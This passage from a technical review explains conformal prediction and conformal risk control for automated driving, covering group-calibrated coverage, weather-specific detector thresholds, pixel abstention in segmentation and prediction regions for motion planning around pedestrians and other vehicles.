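where $\mathbb{P}(G)$ is the group's share of the population. The upper limit assumes scores without ties. For 12 groups, 4,000 examples and a 90% target, coverage in a group with a 5% share lies between 90% and 96%. For a group with a 1% share the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer rules out needlessly wide intervals.

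The same method works with weights in place of groups. For example, a weight that grows with curvature describes a route with more bends than the calibration roads. If the developer lists a set of weight functions, the guarantee holds for every population whose weight is a non-negative combination of them. Marginal coverage is the special case of a single constant weight, and coverage at every input would require all possible weights. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of tracking error at given inputs does not change, so worn tyres could invalidate it.

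If the list of functions has as many free terms as there are examples, the fit passes through every point and the prediction set becomes infinite. Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalise very flexible lists. They give up exact coverage but estimate how far coverage misses the target in any neighbourhood of inputs. On crime-rate data from US communities, they estimated coverage below target in communities with many older residents and above target in those with high incomes, although they had not set out to protect either group. Measured coverage agreed closely with the estimates at the two points they checked. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that developers typically do not know the right list of functions, and reports that the method's sets were much larger than optimal in practice.

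An algorithm can also find the groups. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (Marques and Berenson, 2024) predicts the next position and speed of a simulated robot that crosses slippery patches. It uses one part of the calibration data to grow a decision tree, which divides the robot's states and actions into groups with similar prediction error. It uses a separate part to set the size of the prediction region for each group. Because the groups are fixed before the second part is used, the guarantee holds within each group, though for arbitrary dynamics it covers only the next time step.

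Over 30 runs in each of four environments, the robot with calibrated predictions collided in at most 3% of runs, compared with 30% to 83% for a robot with uncalibrated predictions. The calibrated robot took more steps to reach the goal in three of the four environments, and nearly twice as many in one of them. Marques and Berenson did not test a single calibration for all states, so the comparison does not show how much the local regions contributed. Each extra region needs its own calibration data.

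### The data cost of combined conditions

The number of groups grows quickly when a developer combines conditions. Five types of weather, three light levels and four road types make 60 combinations. The table gives the number of independent calibration situations needed if each combination gets the same number.

| Purpose | Per combination | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set at 90% coverage | 9 | 540 |
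| Finite set at 99% coverage | 99 | 5,940 |
| Vovk's rough minimum for a typical group | 100 | 6,000 |
| Coverage typically between 88% and 92% | 1,000 | 60,000 |

These totals apply only if the developer can seek out each combination. In ordinary driving, some combinations are much rarer than others. If 1% of driving is in fog, 20% is at night and 20% is on rural roads, and the three are independent, then only 0.04% is in fog at night on a rural road. The developer would have to record about 250,000 situations to collect 100 of these.

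With 100 examples per combination and a 90% target, chance alone would leave about six of the 60 combinations with a true coverage below 86%, and the developer would not know which. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with 95% confidence for one combination takes 29 examples if the interval extends to the largest error among them. Guaranteeing it for all 60 at once takes 68 examples per combination, or 4,080 in total. The number needed per combination grows slowly, but the intervals widen because each must extend to the largest of 68 errors instead of 29.

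The method of Gibbs and colleagues could treat the conditions as 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 overlapping groups. This would require far less data but give a weaker guarantee. Suppose 1,000 runs are in rain and 1,000 are at night, with 100 rainy night runs included in both totals. If the intervals miss in exactly those 100 runs, coverage is 90% in rain and 90% at night, but 0% in rain at night.

Weather and light matter even more for a camera-based object detector than for tracking error, and the next section calibrates one by weather group.

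### Whether named groups are enough

Some researchers consider coverage in groups that engineers can name to be enough for a safety argument. Barber and colleagues give a reason in a medical example, where patients want to know that a prediction is accurate for people like them, not for an arbitrary collection of dissimilar people. The impossibility proofs use such arbitrary groups, which no inspector would recognise. A statement such as "90% on bends" also fits directly into an ODD. Reuter and colleagues likewise require interpretable predictions, so that people can trace the vehicle's decisions afterwards.

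The opposing view is that engineers name the conditions they already worry about, so the harmful group is likely to be one that nobody named. In the crime data, for example, coverage was lower in older communities, a problem that was not among the listed concerns. Marques and Berenson let the data define the regions because they do not expect to know beforehand where their model fails. The tracking experiment may be another example, since its groups are bends and gentle roads, and the runs with nearly failed wheels have no guarantee of their own.

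The reported coverage limits how large a group of runs with mostly wrong intervals can be. On bends, the intervals were wrong in 9.2% of runs. A subgroup that makes up a fifth of the bend runs can have a miss rate of at most 46%, but in a subgroup of 9% or less, every interval could be wrong. Runs on bends with two nearly failed wheels could be such a subgroup.

The developer could guard against this without naming the subgroup. To keep the miss rate at or below 10% in any subgroup that makes up at least 5% of bends, coverage on bends has to rise to 99.5%. Barber and colleagues' theorem means that no method can protect all such subgroups with much narrower intervals. The wider intervals would make the vehicle refuse more manoeuvres and stop in its lane more often. Coverage in named groups can therefore support a claim about bends as a whole, but to make a claim about every kind of bend, the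 developer has to state a minimum subgroup size and meet the stricter target that goes with it. Otherwise the developer has to find the weak subgroups by testing and then calibrate them on new data, because the original guarantee doesn't hold for groups chosen after seeing the results.

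## A camera object detector in fog and at night

A camera object detector outputs boxes around possible vehicles and pedestrians, each with a confidence score, and the automated car acts only on boxes whose score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer objects but adds false alarms, which are boxes without a real object. Fog and darkness can reduce the scores of real objects, so a threshold that works on a clear day may discard many of them at night.

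Split conformal prediction treats each outcome as either covered or not, but a detector can be partly right about an image, for example by finding three of four cars. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to losses that measure partial error, such as the fraction of objects missed.

### One threshold worked by hand

The loss for an image is the fraction of its labelled objects with no matching box at or above the threshold. Suppose a fog image shows four cars. The detector gives three of them scores of 0.8, 0.35 and 0.15 and never finds the fourth. The loss is 75% at a threshold of 0.5, 50% at 0.3 and 25% at 0.1. Lowering the threshold never raises the loss, because it can only add boxes.

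For a miss budget $\alpha$ and $n$ calibration images with losses $L_1$ to $L_n$, the developer uses the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\tau) + \dots + L_n(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 is the largest possible loss, as if the detector were going to miss everything in the next image. Here is the calculation for 19 invented fog images and a budget of 20%:

| Threshold | Sum of the 19 losses | Average loss | Corrected average |
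|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 25.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 17.9% | 22.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 15.3% | 19.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 11.1% | 15.5% |

At 0.3 the average is within the budget but the corrected average is not, so the developer chooses 0.2. The correction shrinks as the sample grows. For a 20% budget, the plain average can be at most 15.8% with 19 images and 19.9% with 999.

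If the next image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its expected loss is at most 20%. If a developer already knew the next image's loss, they could pick the highest threshold at which all 20 losses average at most 20%. That threshold would be the same whichever of the 20 images was new, so the new image's expected loss would be at most 20%. The real threshold is never higher than this, because the developer calculates it by assuming the new image has the worst possible loss. Since lowering the threshold never raises the loss, the bound also holds at the real threshold.

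The last step fails for a loss that can rise as the threshold falls. One example is the share of false alarms among the accepted boxes, which rises or falls depending on whether the next box is real. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget. They propose replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at the current threshold or any lower one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only if the original loss nearly always falls as the threshold does. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a falling loss matters only because it makes the choice of threshold stable when one example is left out. Other stable procedures can therefore control the risk too.

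Lowering the threshold always raises the number of false alarms per image, but not always their share of detections. With one threshold, a developer can set a limit on either misses or false alarms, but has to accept the resulting level of the other.

### Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow

In the small November 2026 preprint *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal apply this method to YOLOv8x, a detector trained on the everyday scenes of COCO, without retraining it for driving or bad weather. Their first test uses DAWN, a collection of real traffic images, with 256 usable images of fog, 187 of rain, 243 of sand and 203 of snow. They set a miss budget of 20% and split the images at random into calibration and test halves 200 times, keeping near-duplicates together.

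With a single threshold for all four weather types, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and its miss rate there exceeded the budget in 98% of the splits. With a separate threshold for each type, a form of the group calibration in the previous section, the miss rate was between 18.8% and 19.4% in every type. The drawback was 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

These miss rates are about what the theory predicts. If the losses change smoothly with the threshold, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2/(n+1)$, or about 18% when each half has 93 to 128 images. As with the shuffled scenes of Luo and colleagues, testing on random halves of one collection does not show how the fog threshold would perform in denser fog or with a different camera.

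Night driving was much harder. On BDD100K, a large set of driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back within the budget but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

The object counts in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) imply about 12 road users per BDD100K image. A detector that finds 80% of them therefore returns about ten real boxes among 53 to 127 in total. If the planner braked for every box, the car would hardly move. The calibration is also close to accepting everything the detector produces, which was about 153 candidate boxes per image on BDD100K training images. The miss guarantee holds at night, but this detector is still unusable there without another way to remove false boxes. Any such filter could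 also remove real objects, so the developer would have to include it in the calibration.

A 20% budget is loose for driving, and averaging over images can hide serious misses. Suppose four images each show five cars, all of which the detector finds, and a fifth shows a single pedestrian, whom it misses. The average loss is 20%, which is within the budget. The loss also gives a distant parked car the same weight as a child in front of the vehicle.

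### Setting the price of a miss instead

Because the miss budget leaves false alarms uncontrolled, Taylor and colleagues propose that the user state how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Call this number $\lambda$. As in Chow's rule, the vehicle compares expected costs, here $1-p$ for keeping a box that is real with probability $p$ and $\lambda p$ for dropping it. It should therefore keep the box when

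$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 10$, the cut-off is 9.1%. A second model computes the probabilities from the detector's outputs, such as the box's size, score and overlap with other boxes.

With fixed weights for misses and false alarms, using separate thresholds for each weather type changed the weighted total of these errors by no more than 3% in either direction. Separate thresholds are thus needed to keep the miss rate within a set limit in each condition, but not to minimise the weighted total.

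The price rule gives no bound on misses, and it depends on accurate probabilities. In DAWN fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off contained a real object, so the model understated that chance by almost half. Taylor and colleagues plan to calibrate the rule's $\lambda$ with conformal risk control. The vehicle would then use the more cautious of the user's $\lambda$ and the calibrated one.

### Objects the detector never finds

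The detector produced no matching box for between 11% and 18% of the objects, even at the lowest score it was set to report (0.001). Neither lowering the threshold nor adding calibration images can recover these objects, so this detector cannot meet a miss budget of 10% in these conditions.

The correction raises the minimum budget a little further. If the average loss at the lowest threshold is 18%, then with 100 calibration images the smallest budget any threshold can meet is (18 + 1)/101, or 18.8%. A budget of 20% is therefore close to the strictest possible in the worst condition. A developer who needs a stricter budget has to improve the detector, add another sensor or exclude the condition from the operational design domain (ODD).

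Such objects also violate the theorem's requirement that every image's loss at the lowest threshold be within the budget. An image whose only car goes undetected has a loss of 100% at every threshold. A developer can fix this by adding a setting below the lowest threshold in which the vehicle does not drive on the detector's output, which counts as zero misses. If no threshold passes, the calibration selects this setting, and the driving condition is excluded from the ODD under a rule fixed in advance.

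### Recognising the weather on the road

Choosing the right threshold requires knowing the weather type. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not isolate fog. If a vehicle classifies fog as rain and uses the rain threshold, the 20% bound no longer applies.

When the vehicle cannot distinguish two weather types, it can use the lower of their thresholds. This keeps misses within the budget for both, because lowering a threshold never increases misses, but it increases false alarms. On BDD100K, a vehicle that could not distinguish night from day would have to use a threshold in daylight at least as low as the night-time one.

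Another option is to group the calibration images by the estimator's output. The bound then holds for the group of images that the estimator labels "fog", whether or not they show fog. However, the fog images that it mislabels "rain" would be a small part of the rain group, and the detector could miss most of the objects in them without exceeding that group's bound. A visibility sensor or a weather service would provide the label more directly.

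### Margins around objects already found

Most conformal methods for object detection address a different error, misplaced boxes. They add a margin to each box so that it contains the object's true outline at a chosen rate. Timans and colleagues do this in two steps. The first computes a set of possible labels, such as "car" and "truck", that contains the right one 99% of the time. The second uses the widest margin among those labels, with a target of 90% for the box. They calibrate separately for each class.

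On BDD100K, the boxes reached the 90% target for every class tested, from pedestrians to buses. The full method also met its targets on Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes. A fixed-width margin covered too few large objects, because a margin wide enough for a distant car is too narrow for a bus that fills half the image. In the experiments, scaling the margin by the disagreement among five detectors made coverage more even across object sizes, but the guarantee does not include this.

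Timans and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to objects the detector finds. In their experiments, an object counts as found if a box with a score of at least 0.5 overlaps it sufficiently. Suppose a street has 100 pedestrians, the detector finds 60, and the enlarged boxes contain 54 of those. Coverage is 90%, meeting a 90% target, but 46 pedestrians lack a correct box, including the 40 the detector missed. Badly misplaced boxes also don't count as matches, so calibration excludes the worst position errors and produces smaller margins than it would with them.

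*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) tests margins on the driving datasets KITTI, BDD100K and CODA (a collection of unusual road situations). The 10% miss rate applies to each of the four box coordinates separately. These miss rates can add up to 40%, so the guarantee for a whole box is only 60%. Measured coverage was between 69% and 75%. A 90% guarantee for the whole box would need a miss rate of 2.5% per coordinate, and therefore wider margins.

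Scaling the margins by the detector's uncertainty estimate gave tighter boxes. On BDD100K, the overlap between the enlarged box and the true one, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area, rose from 43% to 46%. At 46% overlap, an enlarged box that contains the object has about twice the object's area. Coverage fell by two to three percentage points but stayed above 60%, although Ries and colleagues describe the gain as having no loss in coverage.

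The detector in the CODA test was trained on BDD100K, but the margins remained valid outside its training conditions because 80% of the CODA data went into calibration. The test does not show what happens when the calibration data come from elsewhere, which a later section covers. As in the work of Timans and colleagues, coverage is a share of the detector's predictions, so it leaves out objects the detector misses.

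### Counting boxes and covering objects

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate the confidence threshold first, then the margins and label sets. In the first step, they only compare the number of boxes with the number of objects, so the loss is zero if an image shows two pedestrians and the detector puts two boxes on a parked car. Taylor and colleagues started from this method but changed the loss.

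The second step does account for positions. It pairs every labelled object with the nearest box, even if that box belongs to something else, and enlarges all boxes until the uncovered share is within the budget. A missed pedestrian therefore counts as an error, unlike in the two methods above. But the calibration can cover the pedestrian by stretching the box of a nearby car. With some combinations of settings, boxes grew as large as the whole image.

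Andéol and colleagues tested the method only on COCO, so they report no driving results. They also set no bound on false alarms. The share of false boxes changes so irregularly with the threshold that the remedy for losses that don't fall steadily generally failed.

Taylor and colleagues reran four of the experiments and found that the published margins for YOLOv8x were much larger than theirs, most likely because the software misplaced the boxes when it processed several images at once. In a rerun with this fault on 300 calibration images, the enlarged boxes were 4.7 times as wide and high as the originals, compared with 1.24 times without the fault. The published error rates were still close to their targets because conformal calibration compensated for the fault by enlarging the boxes, so a developer who checked only the error rate would not have noticed it.

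### Accepting or rejecting each pixel

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road or car, instead of drawing boxes around objects. Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues test abstention on single pixels in *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, presented at a software reliability conference in 2026. They trained three networks on about 171,000 street images recorded from bicycles in Lisbon. The system accepts a pixel's label if two uncertainty scores are below the thresholds for that class. One score measures ambiguity in the image, and the other measures the network's lack of knowledge.

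Each threshold is the most lenient one that keeps the error rate among accepted calibration pixels within the target. Despite the paper's title, this is not conformal risk control as described above, because the rule has no correction for sample size and the error rate among accepted pixels can rise or fall as the threshold tightens. Neighbouring pixels, like frames from one drive, are also far from independent.

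The system missed its targets for some classes even in Lisbon. With a target error of 1%, one network, DINOv2, accepted 98% of path pixels with an error of 0.5%, but 67% of obstacle pixels with an error of 37%. The 37% error is hard to reconcile with the network's reported precision of 84% for obstacles. At that precision, 16% of the pixels it labels as obstacles are wrong, so the error among the accepted 67% could be at most about 24%, even if every wrong pixel were accepted.

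On COCO, overall pixel accuracy fell from about 97% to between 84% and 87%. The ranges below cover all three networks at the same 1% target:

| Class | Pixels accepted | Error among accepted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 82% to 88% | 1.1% to 1.5% |
| Person | 22% to 30% | 7% to 9% |
| Car | 2.5% to 4% | 13% to 17% |
| Bus | 1.5% to 3% | 15% to 19% |

Badjie and colleagues conclude that a change of dataset weakens both the uncertainty scores and the control of errors, and they recommend monitoring and regular recalibration. The evidence on the scores is mixed, since the gap in average uncertainty between wrong and correct pixels narrowed by 10% to 17% in two networks but grew in the third. The reported areas under the risk-coverage curve are also too low to be possible at the stated accuracy. For DINOv2 the area is 0.0065, but a perfect ranking would give about 0.014 at an error rate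 of 16.5%.

The loss of error control is clearer, but its cause is uncertain because the comparison changes the scenes, labels and thresholds at once. The thresholds for cars and buses cannot have come from the Lisbon images, whose classes are path, object and background. A vehicle with these thresholds would reject at least 96% of car pixels, and the few it accepted would be wrong at least 13 times as often as the target allows.

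## Prediction regions around other road users in motion planning

Even a vehicle that detects every pedestrian has to predict where they will walk before it can plan a path around them. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put a conformal radius around each predicted position and make the planner stay outside it. This method bounds the risk of coming too close to anyone during a whole drive. Later work made the regions smaller and accounted for people who react to the car.

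### From recorded trajectories to a collision bound

The planner is a model predictive controller. At each time step, it computes the best sequence of steering and acceleration commands for the next few seconds, carries out only the first command, and then plans again from new observations.

Calibration uses recorded episodes that show how everyone in a scene moved from start to finish:

1. Train a forecaster on some of the episodes and keep $n$ others for calibration.
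2. Choose the number of time steps $T$ in an episode and the total failure probability $\delta$. Each step gets a share of $\delta/T$.
3. For each time and each look-ahead, find the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual position in each calibration episode.
4. Compute the split conformal threshold from these $n$ errors, with a miss rate of $\delta/T$. This is the radius for that time and look-ahead.
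5. While driving, keep the car at least this radius plus a fixed safety distance away from each predicted position.

If a pedestrian is within the radius of the predicted position, the car is at least the safety distance away from the pedestrian. Because the car carries out only the first command of each plan, the proof needs only the regions one step ahead. Each of these fails with a probability of at most $\delta/T$, so the probability that any of the $T$ regions fails is at most $\delta$:

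$$\mathbb{P}(\text{safety distance kept at every step}) \ge 1-\delta$$

Adding up failure probabilities in this way is called a union bound. The regions further ahead don't enter the proof, but they help the car avoid places where it would have no safe next move.

Besides exchangeable episodes, the theorem requires that the car's actions do not change how the pedestrians move and that the controller finds a valid plan at every step.

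### Tests with simulated pedestrians

Lindemann and colleagues first used ORCA, a crowd simulator, with three pedestrians, 2,000 calibration episodes and 20 steps of an eighth of a second. The regions computed at the start contained all the pedestrians' later positions in 498 of 500 test episodes. This was 99.6% coverage against a target of 95%, so the regions were larger than necessary. Compared with planning once at the start, planning again at every step lowered the quantity the planner minimizes by 11% on average.

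In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the car planned twice a second, five seconds ahead. It violated the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs.

Lindemann and colleagues say that this result confirms their theorem, but they changed the method in ways the theorem does not allow. They divided the 5% by 30 steps, although each run had 60, because they considered their calibration data too limited. With 1,500 calibration episodes, this makes the radius the second-largest error, and the union bound over 60 steps is 8%. Dividing by 60 would have selected the largest error and kept the bound at 4%. For each look-ahead, they also used the smallest radius computed at any time in the run, although only the largest would have been safe throughout. They also let the planner break the distance rule for a penalty, so that it could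 always find a plan.

Even without the theorem, the test bounds the violation rate if the runs are independent. One violation in 100 runs gives an upper bound of 4.7% at 95% confidence, by the exact binomial formula. That bound applies only to this intersection and these simulated pedestrians.

### One radius per step or one score per episode

Dividing a 5% total error rate evenly over 20 steps allows 0.25% for each step. A finite prediction radius at that level requires at least 399 calibration episodes, and 60 steps would require at least 1,199.

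The union bound is conservative because errors within an episode tend to occur together. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is off the predicted path for many steps in a row, so the misses are concentrated in a few episodes. If the errors at the 20 steps were independent, a miss rate of 0.25% per step would put a miss in 4.9% of episodes, close to the 5% allowed.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each episode a single score, its largest scaled error:

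$$R = \max(w_1 e_1, \dots, w_T e_T)$$

Here $e_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$ and $w_t$ is a weight. The weights are chosen on a small part of the data to make the regions small, and one conformal threshold $q$ is then computed from the rest. The radius at step $t$ is $q/w_t$. Since each episode counts as one example with one score, the 5% error allowance does not have to be split across time steps, and 19 calibration episodes are enough for a finite radius.

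Without weights, the large errors at the last steps would determine $q$, and the regions for the next moment would be as big as those 2.5 seconds ahead. In one calibration on simulated pedestrians, the fitted radius at the last of 20 steps was about 18 times the radius at the first.

Over 100 random splits of the pedestrian data, with a target of 95%, the union bound covered 99.5% of whole trajectories on average and the single score covered 95.6%. For the altitude of a simulated fighter jet, the figures were 99.3% and 95.3%. Cleaveland and colleagues plot the sizes of the regions and call the single score's regions "significantly smaller", but don't state a percentage.

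If position errors are normally distributed with the same spread in both directions, and all 20 errors in an episode grow and shrink together, raising the allowed miss rate from 0.25% to 5% reduces the region's radius by 29% and halves its area. The reduction is larger when extreme errors are more common, which is how Cleaveland and colleagues explain why the pedestrian regions shrank more than those for the jet. With their roughly 600 calibration episodes, the union bound has to use the largest error at every step, while the single score can ignore the worst 28 episodes.

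A planner that keeps updating its forecasts needs a score that includes the errors of every new forecast, because a threshold for the initial forecasts does not apply to later ones. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the largest scaled error for learned models of a system's motion. *Efficient quantification of time-series prediction error* (2026) finds the weights that minimise the average radius with much less computation than earlier methods.

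Some recent planners still calibrate each step separately, including *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which is for a robot that balances on a ball. According to the paper, its guarantee holds for each step alone, and extending it to the whole horizon would require larger radii. With a 5% miss rate at each of 20 steps, the upper bound on the chance of at least one miss is 100%, so the per-step guarantees ensure nothing about the horizon as a whole.

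### What the episode bound leaves out

The bound covers one whole episode drawn in the same way as the calibration episodes. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the planner knows everyone's current position. If the detector misses a pedestrian, as Taylor and colleagues' detector missed some objects, the planner has no prediction region for that pedestrian and the bound does not cover them. To cover such misses, a developer would have to include the detector in the calibration and record the true positions by other means.

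A 5% risk per episode also allows an average of 50 violations per thousand episodes, or one every ten minutes if each episode lasts 30 seconds. The actual rate may be much lower, because a wrong forecast causes a violation only if the car is close to the pedestrian at the time.

If a developer wants to guarantee at most one violation per 1,000 hours and episodes last 30 seconds, the allowed risk per episode is one in 120,000. Calibration with a single score needs about 120,000 episodes, or 1,000 hours of recordings. The union bound over 60 steps needs 7.2 million episodes, or 60,000 hours.

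### When the regions leave no path

Suppose a car 2 metres wide is on a road 6 metres wide, with a pedestrian at the right-hand edge and a safety distance of 0.5 metres. The car can pass if the radius around the pedestrian's predicted position is at most 3.5 metres. At 4 metres, no path satisfies the constraint, and the car has to stop or ask for help. A region that is too wide makes the car abstain, as under Rabanser's size limit, but here the limit depends on the road. On a road 4 metres wide, the car would have to abstain at any radius above 1.5 metres.

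The theorem assumes that the controller always finds a plan, so the collision bound does not cover stopping when there is no plan. A stopped car may still be in the path of a pedestrian who keeps walking. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which enlarges the regions to allow for some distribution shift, also assumes that the controller always finds a plan.

The failed regions may also be concentrated in the episodes where the controller never abstains. If the controller finds a plan from start to finish in only half of all episodes, the bound for that half rises from 5% to 10%.

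Other planners keep the car moving instead. The planner in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the confidence level so that a feasible path remains. This avoids unnecessary stops, but makes the guarantee weakest where space is tight.

A different approach calibrates the planner's own estimate of its clearance. In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) record how far the planner overestimates the clearance of the path it selects. They compute a conformal threshold from these errors and subtract it from the estimate for each new path. If the result is negative, the path gets no useful certificate, and a vehicle could treat this as a reason to abstain.

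They tested the method on 300 recorded driving sessions from the nuPlan dataset, with one four-second plan per session and a coverage target of 90%:

| Clearance estimate | Amount subtracted | Paths with a certificate of zero or more |
|---|---|---|
| From one predicted future | 1.43 m | 68.7% |
| Average over the worst predicted futures | 0.03 m | 87.3% |

Coverage was between 93.3% and 96.7% for all the estimates tested. The calibration includes the choice of path, so the guarantee applies to the path the planner selects. However, if all the permitted misses fell among the 87.3% of paths with a certificate, 11.5% of those certificates would be wrong. A certificate of zero also guarantees only that the vehicles do not overlap. The other vehicles' movements were recorded, so their drivers could not react to the selected path.

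### When the planner changes how others move

A pedestrian may step onto the road when an approaching car slows down, but wait if it keeps its speed. If new regions make the car more cautious, people will move differently than they did in the calibration data, and the regions' radii may no longer be valid. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift because the vehicle causes it by using its own calibration. The next section covers shifts with outside causes and adjusting the error level while driving.

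Their solution is to calibrate repeatedly:

1. Run the planner with all radii set to zero and record how the agents interact.
2. For each look-ahead from one to ten steps, find the largest prediction error in each interaction and compute the conformal threshold.
3. Move the current radii 80% or 90% of the way to the new thresholds.
4. Run the planner with these radii, record new interactions and repeat until the radii barely change.

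Suppose, for example, that when the planner uses a radius of $r$ metres, other drivers respond in a way that makes a radius of $3 - 0.5r$ metres necessary. If the developer starts from zero and resets the radius to the necessary value each time, the successive radii are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875 metres, and they approach 2 metres. A developer who calibrated only once would stop at 3 metres, twice the 1.5 metres needed when the planner uses that radius.

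If the necessary radius were $4.4 - 1.2r$ instead, it would again equal the radius in use at 2 metres, but each update would land further from that value, on alternating sides. Moving only halfway to each new threshold would make the updates converge. Smaller moves do not help if each extra metre of radius in use raises the necessary radius by more than a metre.

### When repeated calibration converges

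Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges to a single stable state if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the radii change when the distribution of interactions shifts, and the second is how much that distribution shifts when the radii change. Under this condition, each round changes the distribution less than the one before.

They argue that the first sensitivity is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This is doubtful for the measure of shift they use, the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance trajectories have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 86% of interactions have an error of 1 metre and 14% have an error of 5 metres, so the 85% threshold is 1 metre. If 2% of the interactions change from 1 metre to 5, the average shift is only 0.08 metres, but the threshold rises by 4 metres, which gives a sensitivity of 50.

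In the simulations, two or three vehicles start on a circle and drive toward points roughly opposite. With two vehicles, only one uses conformal regions, and the permitted miss rate is 15%. With three, all use them, and the permitted rate is 10%. A run succeeds if the vehicle arrives within 30 seconds and there are no collisions.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions / misses / success | Three vehicles: collisions / misses / success |
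|---|---|---|
| No regions | 43% / – / 57% | 35% / – / 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0% / 0.3% / 90.5% | 2.3% / 40.4% / 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% / 12.4% / 96.5% | 1.0% / 11.0% / 87.5% |
| Repeated, with the forecaster retrained | 1.5% / 4.1% / 97% | 0% / 7.1% / 97% |

Ignoring the shift can make the regions too wide or too narrow. With two vehicles, a single calibration produced regions so wide that 9.5% of runs failed without a collision, some because the vehicles blocked each other. With three vehicles, its regions missed four times as often as permitted. The repeated method used the same total of 1,000 calibration trajectories, 250 in each of four rounds.

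The process did not always settle. With three vehicles and no retraining, it met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the radii began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. Small changes between two rounds therefore do not prove that the radii are stable. The miss rate in this setup was 11.0%, slightly above the target.

The safety guarantee applies only to the stable state, not to the rounds before it. With two vehicles, the miss rate was 0.2% after the first calibration, 16.6% after the second and about 12% after the next two.

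### A guarantee in every round

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, avoid unprotected rounds by starting with a radius that is known to be large enough and shrinking it carefully. Before each update, they add a margin for the reaction it could cause. Let $r$ be the current radius, $q$ the threshold measured with the current planner, and $\kappa$ the most that other people's paths can change, in metres, per metre of change in the radius. The new radius $r'$ has to satisfy

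$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|$$

If $r$ is 2 metres, $q$ is 1 metre and $\kappa$ is 0.25, the smallest valid $r'$ is 1.2 metres. To allow for the reaction, the car therefore reduces $r$ by 0.8 metres instead of 1 metre. The convergence theorem requires $\kappa$ to be below one third.

In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away from the car, but the forecaster did not account for this reaction. With 1,000 runs per round and a 90% target, the radius settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target throughout. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the extra margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds before it recovered. In a second test, with six simulated drones, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre even though $\kappa$ was 0.6, above the theorem's limit. All the methods avoided collisions, probably because the other drones had learned to keep clear,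 so this test does not show a safety benefit.

The guarantee depends on a valid limit on how strongly people react, and such a limit may not exist in traffic. A pedestrian either crosses or waits, and a slight change in the car's speed can reverse that decision and move their path by several metres. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can estimate the limit from data, but the estimate can miss these rare reversals. Binny and Dixit's method doesn't need a limit for each person because it measures the reactions after every change.

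However, measuring them on public roads would be dangerous at first. Without prediction regions, the vehicles in the two-vehicle simulation collided in more than 40% of runs. A developer would therefore have to run the early rounds in a simulator, and the resulting radii would be valid on the road only if real people reacted to the car as the simulated ones did. Binny and Dixit leave tests on physical robots to future work.

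## Conformal sets calibrated on one kind of driving and used on another

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a distribution shift can reduce coverage, using the nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore.

Their forecaster takes two seconds of a vehicle's motion and predicts its position six seconds later by holding its speed and heading constant. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, which exceeded 9.4 metres in half of the 49,787 forecasts. With 1,000 calibration examples drawn at random from the whole collection and a 90% coverage target, the radius was 24.0 metres and coverage was 90.1%.

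### A new city and a new manoeuvre

Ninety percent of forecasts had errors below 23.9 metres in Boston and 23.7 metres in Singapore, so a radius calibrated in Boston remains valid in Singapore.

The 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 metres on straight driving to 29.7 metres on turns. A radius of 20.3 metres, calibrated on vehicles driving straight, covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles, so the miss rate was more than three times the permitted 10%. None of the 1,000 random calibration sets gave 90% coverage on turns. Corrections for the shift raised average coverage to between 90.5% and 96.9%, but they enlarged the radius to between 30 and 37 metres, which is wide enough to cover most junctions.

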